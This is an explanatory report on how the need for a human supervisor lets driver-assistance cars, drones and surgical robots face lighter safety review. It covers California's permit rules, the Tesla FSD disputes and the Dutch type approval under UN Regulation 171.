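# Human oversight as a ground for lighter safety review of civilian drones, cars and surgical robots

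## What human oversight means and how it can excuse a machine from review

Human oversight is a person's duty and ability to watch a machine and to correct or stop it. That person may be a driver, a remote pilot, a surgeon or a paid employee in a test car, and in several branches of safety law their presence affects how closely an authority examines the machine. California requires no autonomous-vehicle permit for a car that steers and controls its own speed while its driver watches the road. EU law does not class a drone as "autonomous" if its pilot can step in during the flight, so the operator avoids the stricter rules for autonomous flight. A surgical robot under a surgeon's control usually reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the robot is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale and avoids the fuller review that a new high-risk device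 would face.

These arrangements rest at least partly on the assumption that the supervisor will catch the machine's mistakes. That assumption is sometimes good, but a surgeon who moves an instrument with her own hands is in a very different position from a driver who has had nothing to do for forty minutes, even if a lawyer might describe both as "in control".

### The driving levels

Most of the vocabulary for classifying machines by how much supervision they need comes from cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard reference from an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, defines six levels of driving automation. A feature's level depends on who does each part of the driving: controlling steering and speed, watching for objects and events, and the "fallback", which is taking over when the automation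 can no longer operate. It also depends on whether the feature works everywhere or only under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Where it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
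| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person, when asked | Set conditions |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

For oversight, the important line is between Levels 2 and 3. In an early summary chart, SAE International's *Automated Driving*, the human driver monitors the road up to Level 2, and the system monitors it from Level 3 up. The online guide *Driving Automation Definitions* puts it more bluntly: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

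Level 3 is awkward because the person in the seat may stop watching but must take over when the car signals. They must also react to obvious mechanical trouble, such as a broken suspension, even if the car gives no signal. At Level 4, the same person is a passenger and can sleep.

The manufacturer assigns a feature's driving automation level. SAE International holds that no test can conclusively verify the level, because it expresses what the designers intend the feature and the person to do. Misuse therefore does not change the level. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, and a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over. Extra supervision does not change the level either, so a prototype intended for Level 4 stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. A regulator can therefore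 conclude from a Level 2 label that someone is supposed to be watching, but not whether anyone is.

SAE International calls its levels of driving automation technical rather than legal, but regulators have adopted them. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the state's testing rules, defines automated driving systems to include only Levels 3, 4 and 5.

Writers on drones have loosely copied the car scale. In roboticlab.eu's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, the pilot flies by hand at Level 0, the drone follows programmed waypoints at Level 2, and it needs no pilot at Level 5. But at Level 3 the drone pilot must still be alert and ready to take control at any time, which is a Level 2 duty on the car scale. Surgical researchers have a similar scale, running from robots that reproduce the surgeon's hand movements to a robot that would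 operate alone. Before applying a level number from one field to another, it is best to check what the human has to do at that level in each.

### Four kinds of exemption

No statute or standard lists the ways a supervised machine can be excused from review or given a lighter one. The arrangement below is meant to make the cases easier to compare, and a lawyer in any one of these fields might divide the subject differently.

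1. The machine falls outside the legal definition of "autonomous". The Californian car and the EU drone both belong here. California DMV, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines autonomous technology as technology able to drive "without active physical control or monitoring by a human operator", and a car that needs a watching driver does not fit.
2. The machine gets a lighter route to market, as the surgical robot does with 510(k) clearance.
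3. Legislators leave the machine to another law. The EU's AI Act contains a duty to design for human oversight, but for cars and drones it mostly defers to existing vehicle and aviation law.
4. An authority allows the machine to depart from a rule. EU vehicle law has a procedure of this sort for new technology that existing rules do not fit, provided the maker shows that safety does not suffer.

Human supervision matters to a different degree in each of these four cases. Under a definition like California's, a car falls outside the permit system because it needs a person watching. In a 510(k) clearance, the surgeon's control is one part of a wider comparison between a new device and an old one. The AI Act defers to vehicle and aviation law based on the type of product, whether or not anyone is watching. When a maker asks to depart from a rule, the watching driver is part of the argument that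 the design is safe enough, which the authority can accept or reject.

Very few of these machines are entirely unregulated. Borson and Xu (2022), in *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems*, compared aviation, motor vehicles and medical devices on two continents. They argued that authorities will keep regulating self-driving cars as cars and diagnostic software as a medical device, because each field builds on its existing rules. A Level 2 car in California still has to meet federal vehicle standards, and its maker can still be sued if the car hurts someone.

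The exemption often removes a check that would take place before the machine reaches the public. The courts are a poor substitute, at least for the people in the first accidents. As Borson and Xu point out, negligence law applies case by case and after the fact, so a manufacturer finds out whether its design was reasonable only once somebody has sued. Until then, safety depends a good deal on the supervisor.

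### What a supervisor has to do

To correct a machine, a supervisor must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and do it before the harm becomes unavoidable. SAE International describes a similar sequence for driving (detection, recognition, classification and response), and the events to be detected include any errors that the automation has not diagnosed in itself. A Level 2 driver must therefore watch both the road and how the car is handling it.

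Supervising a machine is harder than it sounds because the supervisor has to guess what it is about to do, whereas a person driving by hand knows their own next move. If a car has not yet begun to brake for a stopped lorry, the supervisor cannot tell at that moment whether it will.

A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second and needs roughly 55 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road. If a stationary lorry comes into view 110 metres ahead, the driver has about two seconds to notice it, understand that the car is not responding and press the brake. Waiting one second to see whether the car will respond uses up half of that time. Researchers use the term "take-over time" for the interval between the warning or visible hazard and the supervisor's first effective action. A supervisor can step in soon enough only if the take-over time is shorter than the time available,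 which varies greatly between machines. A surgeon can often stop an instrument and think, while a remote pilot loses some of the available time to delay in the radio link.

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) sets out what a developer would need to show before relying on test drivers. The driver must be alert, able to respond in time, and able to handle the vehicle's failures adequately. The failures must also be of a kind and frequency that a human can supervise. This last condition depends on the machine, so a company cannot meet it by hiring better drivers.

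### The harm-rate formula

Koopman and Osyk treat the person and the car as one combined system. Its failures include the product of two rates: how often the automation fails, and how often the supervisor fails to rescue it. In its simplest form:

harm rate = rate of dangerous machine errors × (1 − intervention rate)

The intervention rate is the share of cases needing human correction in which the supervisor makes the correction in time. A correct response that comes too late counts as a miss.

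Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them. Over 100,000 miles, the car makes 100 errors and the driver misses one. Engineers then make these errors ten times rarer, but the driver, who now has less reason to worry, catches only 90% of them. Over the same distance, the car makes ten errors and the driver still misses one, so the improvement has made nobody safer.

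More generally, a tenfold cut in the machine's errors helps only if the share that the supervisor misses grows less than tenfold. If the driver of the improved car caught 80% of its errors, two would get through every 100,000 miles, and the upgrade would have doubled the danger. The missed share cannot exceed 100%, however, so a sufficiently reliable machine is safer even without supervision. A car with one dangerous error per million miles would be safer than both versions above even if its driver were asleep. The problem arises with machines of intermediate reliability, which fail too rarely to keep a person alert but still often enough to need watching.

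Koopman and Osyk argue that this is a real problem for road testing, and that supervising gets harder as the automation matures. The underlying effect, called automation complacency, is that supervisors check less as the machine proves reliable. The formula does not give the size of this effect, which has to be measured by experiment. If it is large, a company should demand more of its test drivers as the software improves, at least until the car on its own is nearly as safe as a human driver.

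The car in the example would have one uncaught error per 100,000 miles, or 1,000 per 100 million miles. RAND, an American research institute, calculated from 2013 figures that drivers in the United States had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The car would do no worse than those drivers only if at most about one in thirteen of its uncaught errors injured somebody, assuming one injury each time and no other source of harm. The share might well be that low, since other drivers swerve and many errors happen on empty roads. The formula gives only the rate of uncaught errors, so working out the injury rate requires a separate estimate of how often those errors injure somebody. The formula also leaves out the harm a supervisor can add, for instance by braking hard for no reason in front of a lorry.

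A deeper problem is that the formula treats all errors alike. Strigini (2021) argued that how much safety a monitor adds depends on which hazardous situations the main system gets into. That point was about safety monitors in general, but it could also be true of a human monitor. Suppose 98 of the first car's 100 errors are slow drifts out of lane, which the driver always catches, and two are sudden swerves, of which the driver catches one. The intervention rate is 99%. An update then removes 90 of the drifts and none of the swerves, leaving eight drifts and two swerves. The driver catches nine of these ten errors, so the intervention rate drops to 90%.

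These figures are the same as before, but here they result from the engineers fixing the easy errors first, not from the driver becoming complacent. An intervention rate therefore applies only to a particular pairing of person and machine, and one measured before a software update may be wrong after it.

### Why the intervention rate is hard to measure

The intervention rate is the number of times a person intervened divided by the number of times the machine needed correcting. The second number is hard to get because nobody counts it on ordinary roads.

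Crash reports mainly cover cases where a supervisor intervened too late or not at all. They omit similar failures that didn't cause a crash because the other car moved. Takeover logs, which record when a person switched off or overrode the automation, mainly contain successful interventions. Many of these were unnecessary, because the driver was just nervous or wanted a different lane, or because the car would have braked half a second later anyway.

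This can mislead badly. In an invented example, a fleet logs 1,000 takeovers and ten crashes in which the driver did nothing. If every takeover was needed, drivers stepped in 1,000 times out of 1,010, or about 99% of the time. If only 90 of the takeovers were needed, the rate is 90 out of 100, or 90%. If drivers also missed 20 errors that by luck caused no harm and so went unrecorded, it is 90 out of 120, or 75%. The same records are compatible with all three rates, and by the formula above, a supervisor who catches 75% of errors lets through 25 times as many as one who catches 99%.

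Developers can narrow the gap by replaying a takeover in simulation to judge whether a crash would have followed. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, including how other road users would have behaved, and the method leaves out dangerous moments when nobody took over and luck prevented a crash. Better recording would reveal some of these if someone reviewed footage of the apparently uneventful miles. *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes that companies base the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture. That seems right, given how little a raw count of takeovers reveals.

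An experimenter can avoid the problem by staging the hazard. If the researcher makes the car steer at an obstacle, a correction is clearly needed, and the intervention rate is the share of drivers who made it in time. But the drivers are usually in a simulator or on a test track for about an hour, and they know they are in a study.

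## California's permit rule and cars that need a watching driver

California requires a permit for autonomous vehicles on its public roads. Under section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code, technology counts as autonomous only if it has the "capability" to drive without a human operator's "active physical control or monitoring". The words "or monitoring" exclude a car that somebody has to watch, even if it can steer itself for hours.

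The legislators evidently wanted to exclude ordinary driver aids. An older version of the section, available from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, excludes cars whose only automation is adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, automatic emergency braking or something similar. In 2021 the legislators added the condition that the vehicle meet SAE International's definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. A Level 2 car, whose driver must watch throughout, fails both conditions.

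The state's DMV writes the detailed rules, and it overhauled them in April 2026. Under its *Order to Adopt*, an autonomous vehicle must be "capable of operating without the active physical control or monitoring by a natural person" and "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Level 3, 4 or 5. The previous rules expressly excluded driver assistance that could not do the driving "without the constant control or active monitoring of a natural person". The DMV removed that exclusion, as it explained in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), but a Level 2 car still falls outside the definition because a person must monitor it.

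The words "designed with the goal" are new, and they matter for prototypes, which cannot yet do what their makers intend. SAE International leaves the choice of automation level to the manufacturer, but the DMV can now check that level against a wider range of evidence, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage.

### What a permit holder has to do

A company that tests an autonomous car with a person at the wheel needs a Drivered Testing Permit. Under the 2026 rules of California DMV, the company must:

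- try the car under controlled conditions that resemble the roads it will use, and reasonably conclude that it is safe to operate there;
- prove that it can pay $5 million in damages;
- describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, which the DMV may show to outside experts;
- put a test driver in the driver's seat, whom it has trained and certified as competent, and who watches both the road and the system and can take over immediately;
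- identify every test car to the DMV, including its software version;
- carry members of the public only for free.

The company must also report crashes and any takeover that follows a system failure. The DMV requires none of this from the maker of a Level 2 car. The maker can sell the car to anybody, and the person who supervises the automation needs only an ordinary driving licence.

Until 2026, permit holders reported every "disengagement", meaning any time the autonomous mode went off, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. The California DMV dropped these reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies now report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Commenters had asked for this measure, partly to spare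 companies from reporting routine events.

The change deals with one problem with takeover counts by excluding takeovers caused by nervous drivers or changes of plan. But the company now has to decide what counts as a malfunction. Suppose the software sees a cyclist, wrongly predicts that she will stop, and pulls out in front of her. The company might conclude that it had nothing to report because every component worked, although test drivers are there to catch exactly this kind of mistake. The DMV could reply that its definition includes "degraded" driving. Either way, the reports still omit the harmless misses, so they cannot be used to calculate an intervention rate. The DMV does not have even these reports for Level 2 cars.

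### Uber's cars in 2016

A definition that excludes cars needing a monitor could exempt every early prototype, since they all need one. In December 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber put cars it called self-driving on the streets of San Francisco without a testing permit, arguing that they were not autonomous under California law because a person sat at the wheel and watched them. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations about a week later, and Uber got a permit the following year.

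Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who criticised Uber at the time, repeated his answer in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (Smith, 2021). The legislators had provided for test drivers, who must sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be able to take over. If having a monitoring driver exempted a car from the law, those provisions would apply to no car. Smith wrote that, as a matter of legislative intent, autonomous vehicles that a company tests with a driver "cannot be a null set", even though the idea may sound like a contradiction.

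This point is hard to rebut, and the DMV's rules support it. Both the old and new versions include a sentence to the effect that a person monitoring a test vehicle does not change its status.

That still leaves the question of how to tell a supervised prototype from an ordinary Level 2 car. In both, the person at the wheel has much the same job of watching and stepping in when the software makes a mistake. The distinction therefore has to depend on either what the machine can do or what its maker is trying to build, and in the next dispute those two criteria supported opposite conclusions.

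### Tesla's city-street feature and Smith's argument

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) steers and controls the car's speed on city streets while the driver supervises. Tesla wrote to the DMV that FSD was a Level 2 feature. The DMV accepted that, so Tesla's customers could use FSD without a testing permit. In January 2022, the department told Tesla that it was reconsidering the question.

The public can see little of how the DMV reasoned. When the department answered a records request in May 2021, it withheld emails between its lawyers, programme staff and senior officials, saying that disclosure would discourage candid internal discussion. It also blacked out part of a memo about a call with Tesla (California DMV, 2021).

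Smith partly agreed with Tesla. He distinguished a system's functional level, which is what the developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. FSD was functionally driver assistance, but its name made plain that Tesla aspired to an automated driving system. Smith argued that California's testing rules must cover systems that have not yet reached their developers' goals, because a system that had reached its goal would not need the testing.

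He also reconciled this with the wording of section 38750. A system under development arguably has the capability to drive without a human monitor but lacks the capability to do so *safely*. He observed that some children can drive a car, though it is less clear that they can do so safely.

Smith had been less critical of Tesla in 2016. Tesla did not then call its cars self-driving, and they were on the road mainly because their owners wanted to get somewhere, while Uber's were there to develop its technology. By 2021 he thought this distinction had weakened. Tesla was using the word "beta", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had written that internal testing could not cover every combination of hardware and conditions. The company warned a select group of customers that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to be ready to act immediately. This role is much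 like a test driver's, and the statute lets a manufacturer designate people other than its employees as test drivers.

The reply is that the law concerns what a feature can do now. Section 38750 covers technology that "has" a capability, and nobody could prudently leave FSD unwatched. Smith's distinction between driving and driving safely also makes the rule too broad. A car with lane keeping and cruise control can follow a straight, empty road unwatched for a while, though not safely, and nobody thinks its maker needs a testing permit. To exclude that car, Smith has to rely on the maker's aims.

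Designers' intentions do matter in law, though, because the SAE levels depend on them. Smith conceded that the version of the SAE standard then in the DMV's rules lacked the statement, included in later versions, that supervised road testing leaves a feature's level unchanged. The 2026 rules refer to the April 2021 version, which includes that statement.

Tesla can still answer that it designed the current release for a supervising driver, and that a future release without one would be a different feature. Tesla is right if "the feature" means the software in the car today, but if it means the product that Tesla is building through a long series of updates, Smith is right and the owners are helping to test it.

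The new words "designed with the goal" do not settle the matter, though they look like a step towards Smith's reading. In the DMV's 2025 proposal, the phrase also applied to operating without a human monitor, so a maker's goal would have been enough. In the final text, the car must be "capable" of operating without one, and the goal counts only towards the SAE level. A prototype that still needs watching meets the capability requirement only on something like Smith's reading, in which a car can be capable of driving alone even if it cannot do so safely. The DMV presumably has to accept that reading for the prototypes of companies that hold permits, or its test-driver rules would again apply to nothing. If it does, it is harder to explain why the same reading should not apply to FSD.

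The practical consequences of requiring a permit may explain some of the DMV's caution. The fees would be small for a carmaker. The DMV charges $3,600 for an original application covering up to ten cars and twenty drivers and $50 for each further batch of that size, so 100,000 cars would cost about $500,000. But Tesla would also have to train and certify every owner who used the feature and identify them to the state, and it could hardly keep selling FSD as a consumer product if it did. Smith wrote his essay when only selected customers had the beta, and his comparison with test drivers works better for a small group than for everyone who buys the option.

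### Tesla's ride service

Tesla also carries paying passengers in California, in cars that run the same supervised software with a Tesla employee at the wheel. These rides fall under a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers for money. According to *Track 1A Decision*, by CPUC commissioner Baker (2026), a company with autonomous vehicles usually gets its DMV permit first and then applies to the CPUC for a charter-party carrier permit, the kind that a limousine firm has. The CPUC runs separate programmes for autonomous services, with additional requirements.

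Tesla has only the charter permit. The CPUC granted it in March 2025 for a service in which Tesla employees drive, and Engadget's *Tesla gets approval for ride-hailing business in California* reported at the time that it did not cover autonomous vehicles. A year later, an interviewer said he had taken a Tesla "robotaxi" in San Francisco, and Pat Tsen, the CPUC's deputy executive director, replied, "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service." Legally, the person at the wheel is the driver, not a safety monitor, as EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reported.

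Tsen compared the service to a driver using supervised automation while working for Uber, according to The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms*. The comparison seems legally fair, because an Uber driver can switch on a Level 2 feature without asking anyone. But Tesla, unlike an Uber driver, develops the software and plans to remove the driver. It also employs the driver and learns from how the driver and the system work together.

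The classification greatly affects what outsiders can find out. Operators in the CPUC's autonomous programmes report each trip's location, miles travelled, time spent idling, and any stop that lasts more than two minutes or needs remote help, and the CPUC publishes the data every quarter. Electrek (2026) confirmed with Tsen's remarks that Tesla reports none of it. Tesla also has little testing record with the DMV. Armenio, in *Tesla Cybercab faces a setback*, cites Reuters figures that the company has logged 562 autonomous test miles in the state since 2016 and none since 2019.

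The classification also affects who can charge fares. A company that declares its car autonomous and tests it with an employee at the wheel may not charge the public for rides. Tesla, which also puts an employee at the wheel but declares its car to be Level 2, may charge for them.

Tesla has a reasonable case that its drivers are useful. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's driverless cars standing in traffic lanes and junctions. In comments to the CPUC, Tesla (2026) pointed out that its cars, with people driving them, completed all their rides that day. This is a real advantage of having a driver, but drivers can see dead traffic lights coming, so the outage is weak evidence of whether they would catch a sudden steering error after an uneventful hour.

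In its reply comments, Tesla added that it audits its drivers after training and tells passengers before the ride that the car uses a Level 2 system. It opposed Uber's proposal that the CPUC regulate how Level 2 carriers describe their vehicles. Tesla has also called data reporting for Level 2 services burdensome. Reporting may be burdensome, but Tesla is asking the state to rely on its drivers while withholding trip records that would help show how well they perform.

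The state's 2026 decisions have left this arrangement in place. The new DMV rules do not alter the CPUC's separate requirements, as the law firm Covington noted in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Baker's proposed decision of September 4 covers exemptions, the reinstatement of permits, operating conditions, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but has no section on Level 2 ride services. The commissioners can vote on it no earlier than October 8, 2026.

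Tesla does seek autonomous status elsewhere. In August 2026, Nevada's transport regulator approved the company to offer paid rides in fully autonomous vehicles in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Tesla may operate up to 5,000 vehicles in the first twelve months, compared with 1,000 for Waymo (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*, 2026).

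### The dispute over product names

The DMV treated Tesla's cars as Level 2 but objected to how Tesla advertised them. The department has a rule against describing a car as autonomous when it is not. Consumer groups cited that rule in Center for Auto Safety's *CWD and CAS Tesla Autopilot Letter to DMV 2019* (2019), which asked for an investigation of the "Autopilot" name. The DMV eventually brought a case alleging that from May 2021 Tesla had used labels such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" to suggest that its cars could drive themselves.

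In December 2025 the DMV gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence, according to the department's announcement, carried by SCVNews. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing, so the DMV dropped the suspension on February 17, 2026 (Korosec, 2026, *Tesla dodges 30-day suspension in California after removing Autopilot*).

Smith had read the name "Full Self-Driving" as evidence of what Tesla was building, and so as a reason to require a permit. In the advertising case, the DMV treated the names as misleading descriptions of a car that needs a driver, a problem that can be remedied by changing the names. A more accurate name may well help if it makes drivers watch more carefully, but changing the name does not involve checking whether they do.

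### No federal approval fills the gap

Unlike in Europe, no national authority in the United States approves a car's design before sale. Under federal law, the manufacturer certifies that its own car meets the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes those standards and can investigate defects afterwards. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but none specifies how well a Level 2 feature must steer through a junction or how the car must check that its driver is watching.

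A maker can therefore send a new version of a Level 2 feature to cars in California by software update without any state or federal official assessing it first. Federal officials are working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). If those requirements apply only to Level 3 and above, as California's permit rule does, they will not cover cars that need a watching driver either.

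## Europe's approval of Tesla's supervised driving system

In the European Union, a national authority rather than the carmaker must examine and certify a vehicle or component before sale. This step, called type approval, also covers driver assistance. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, therefore tested Tesla's supervised driving feature, which needs no permit in California, for about 18 months and approved a European version on 10 April 2026. Tesla sold it in Europe as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" until October. After objections from Germany's transport ministry, the company renamed it "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*.

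RDW reviewed Tesla's system and approved it as driver assistance. The car had to meet a lower standard because the driver must supervise it, and European rules rely on the driver to handle what the system cannot. Where the system did not meet even those rules, RDW exempted Tesla from them until the EU's member states could vote. Both the lower standard and the exemptions assume that drivers supervise well, and RDW has published little evidence about whether they do.

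### What UN Regulation 171 requires

The main rules are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from UNECE, the United Nations' economic commission for Europe. EU authorities apply UNECE's vehicle regulations. Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed for long stretches while the driver remains responsible, and treats them as Level 2.

The drafters expected these systems to be incomplete. If the car detects a risk of collision, it must "aim to" avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car may be unable to recognise some of its own limits, provided the maker satisfies the authority that this does not make the system unsafe. The drafters also accepted that a car might not follow every country's traffic rules, and wrote that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this".

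The other requirements are meant to make that assumption true. A driver with a realistic reaction time must be able to control the car's actions, including its failures. The driver must be able to override the system at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating. The car must also monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and looking at the dashboard does not count as looking at the road.

If the driver looks away at more than 10 km/h, the original version of the regulation sets these latest times for the car to react:

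| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance covered at 50 km/h | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | Tell the driver to look at the road | 69 m | 139 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the warning more strongly, with sound or vibration | 111 m | 222 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take back control | 181 m | 361 m |
| 18 seconds | Start bringing itself to a safe stop | 250 m | 500 m |

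A separate sequence applies when the driver's hands are off the wheel. The car must warn the driver after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. It must escalate the warning within another ten seconds and begin the safe stop within ten more. If the car has to make a safe stop more than once in a drive, it must lock the driver out of the system until the next start.

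A driver can comply with these limits and still miss a hazard, though makers can set stricter ones. In the earlier example of a stationary lorry, the driver had two seconds to react. Someone who reads a message for four seconds at 100 km/h travels 111 metres without triggering any compulsory warning. This kind of monitoring catches long lapses and probably discourages short ones, but it cannot ensure that the driver is looking when the car makes a mistake.

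A driver can also pass the monitoring check by watching the road while thinking about work. UNECE concedes that monitoring systems are "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The drafters also expected drivers to become more complacent as driving systems improve. Researchers have tried to measure this effect in experiments.

### Article 39 and hands-free driving in towns

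Regulation 171 originally had no provisions for hands-free driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) describes later amendments that let manufacturers omit the hands-on warning in some cases. But Reuters reported that EU rules permit hands-free systems only on motorways. Tesla's system also works hands-free on city streets, so the company needed an exemption.

Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) provides one for new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. The maker must:

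- explain why the technology is incompatible with them;
- describe the safety and environmental effects, and the measures that keep protection at least equivalent to what the rules in question provide;
- present test results proving that equivalence.

An authority that accepts the case can grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, though other member states may accept it in writing. Full EU approval needs the European Commission's authorisation, on which the member states vote in a committee.

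Ford also got approval under Article 39 for BlueCruise, its hands-free motorway system, as RDW noted when it announced the Tesla decision. But driving in a town is harder to supervise than motorway driving, because pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars can leave the driver much less time to react.

Under the equivalence test, if the rule requires a hand on the wheel in towns, the maker has to show that a hands-free driver watched by a camera is at least as safe. A hand on the wheel shows little about where the driver is looking, so a camera could be the better safeguard. But a driver whose hands are in their lap has to reach further for the wheel. The most direct evidence would be take-over times for ordinary drivers in both conditions, measured on the same hazards in town traffic.

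An exemption under Article 39 can become the general rule, because once the Commission authorises the approval, it must take steps to adapt the legislation. For a UN regulation, that means proposing an amendment. The authorisation must last at least 36 months, though the Commission can cap the number of vehicles.

In January 2026, before RDW's decision, a UN working party endorsed amendments that let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety watchdog, said in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) that this opened the door to "risky" technology. GlobalAutoRegs recorded that Norway's delegate also had reservations, because the changes might bring driver assistance too close to automated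 driving.

The objection seems reasonable, because a driver who must confirm an overtaking manoeuvre thinks about it first, while one who finds out as the car pulls out has to judge it in a hurry. Even these amendments would require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel in towns, so Tesla's system goes further than rules the Council already considered risky.

### RDW's evidence

RDW explained its approval after the responsible Dutch minister answered questions in parliament on 16 June 2026. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its staff made more than 1,000 test runs and spent over 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including on busy city streets and in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. It compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that did not, checked how Tesla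 had collected the data, and had its own experts review the company's statistics.

RDW also required monthly reports instead of yearly ones. It said that by June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

RDW scrutinized the feature far more than any authority in California did before Tesla's customers used it. This is good evidence that RDW did not just accept the company's word.

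RDW bases its safety claim on the driver. When it announced the approval, it said that continuous, strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it had changed the wording to "at least as safe as". RDW did not explain the change, but the new wording is closer to the legal test of equivalence.

Tesla's monitoring checks that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel. A persistently inattentive driver gets a series of warnings and then temporarily loses access to the system. RDW said that drivers cannot, for example, read a newspaper while the system is on.

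### How much the evidence reveals about drivers

The 1,000 test runs mainly show what the car does in chosen situations. They can also show that the camera detects when a tester looks away and that the warnings come on time. But testers know to expect something, so the runs provide little evidence of how quickly an owner would react in everyday driving.

The 1.8 million kilometres come closer to normal driving, but RDW describes the cars as test vehicles, and their drivers may have been more careful than the average customer. The distance is also short for a study of crashes. At the American injury rate cited earlier, ordinary drivers would have roughly one injury in 1.8 million kilometres. A system that doubled that rate could still cover the distance without injuring anyone.

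This may be why Tesla's European study used indirect indicators, including hard braking, sharp turns, honking and turn-signal use. Seven road-safety researchers who examined the study's method for Reuters also objected to its small sample, according to UA.News' *Tesla sought to reduce scope of FSD review in the Netherlands*. In their view, the data do not prove that the system prevents crashes or deaths. A car that makes fewer sharp turns can still drive smoothly towards a hazard it has not recognised, and safety then depends on whether the driver brakes.

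The 24 million Dutch kilometres involve ordinary owners and measure how the person and the car perform together, which is in one sense the right thing to measure. At the same American rate, drivers would have had eleven or twelve reported injuries over that distance. New cars on Dutch roads should have fewer, so a record of no injuries would be only mildly reassuring. But RDW does not define "relevant" or make clear whether the system was switched on for all of those kilometres.

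The owners had used the system for about two months at most. If they become less careful with experience, results from this period will overstate how well they supervise it later.

RDW's monthly reports could in principle settle this. Under Regulation 171, the maker must report at least:

- crashes that cause an injury needing medical help or set off an airbag or similar protection;
- the number of equipped cars and the distance driven with the system active;
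- how often the car began a safe stop because the driver did not respond;
- how often the system switched itself off, and why;
- the share of the distance driven with a speed setting above the limit.

Only the count of safe stops directly measures the driver's attention, and it covers only drivers who ignored every warning. The list does not include the intervention rate, which is how often drivers corrected the car, or how often a correction was needed and nobody made it. RDW and Tesla can agree on additional data, but RDW has not published any such figures.

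If few people were hurt over enough kilometres, a defender of the approval could reasonably argue that the combined safety record of driver and system is what matters, not how often drivers correct the system's mistakes. The argument is weaker when software updates change the system, because a good record may depend on attentive drivers using one version and be a poor guide to the safety of less attentive drivers using a later one.

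### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla has published a larger set of European data, covering more than 100 million kilometres driven between April and August 2026 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania. Cars using the system had three collisions on motorways and nine on other roads, compared with 137 and 490 for manually driven vehicles, as Reuters reported.

The counts can be compared only after dividing each by the distance driven in that mode, however large the difference looks. Even those rates could mislead, because drivers choose when to switch the system on and may well drive the hardest stretches themselves. A fair comparison would match the roads, weather and type of car, and would include crashes that happened just after a driver took over.

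Tesla's American safety figures are less reliable. In November 2024 the company sent RDW a link to its safety report and claimed that more use of the system "leads to safer roads". After the Dutch approval, a Tesla manager sent Swedish regulators slides claiming that cars using the system travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* reported that the company had compared its own rate of crashes in which airbags deployed with a national rate that included much milder crashes, and had compared its cars with the average vehicle, which was much older.

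The slides also included the claim that the system could have saved 32,000 lives. The figure is based on a scenario in which a Tesla replaces every vehicle in the United States, including motorcycles and freight trucks.

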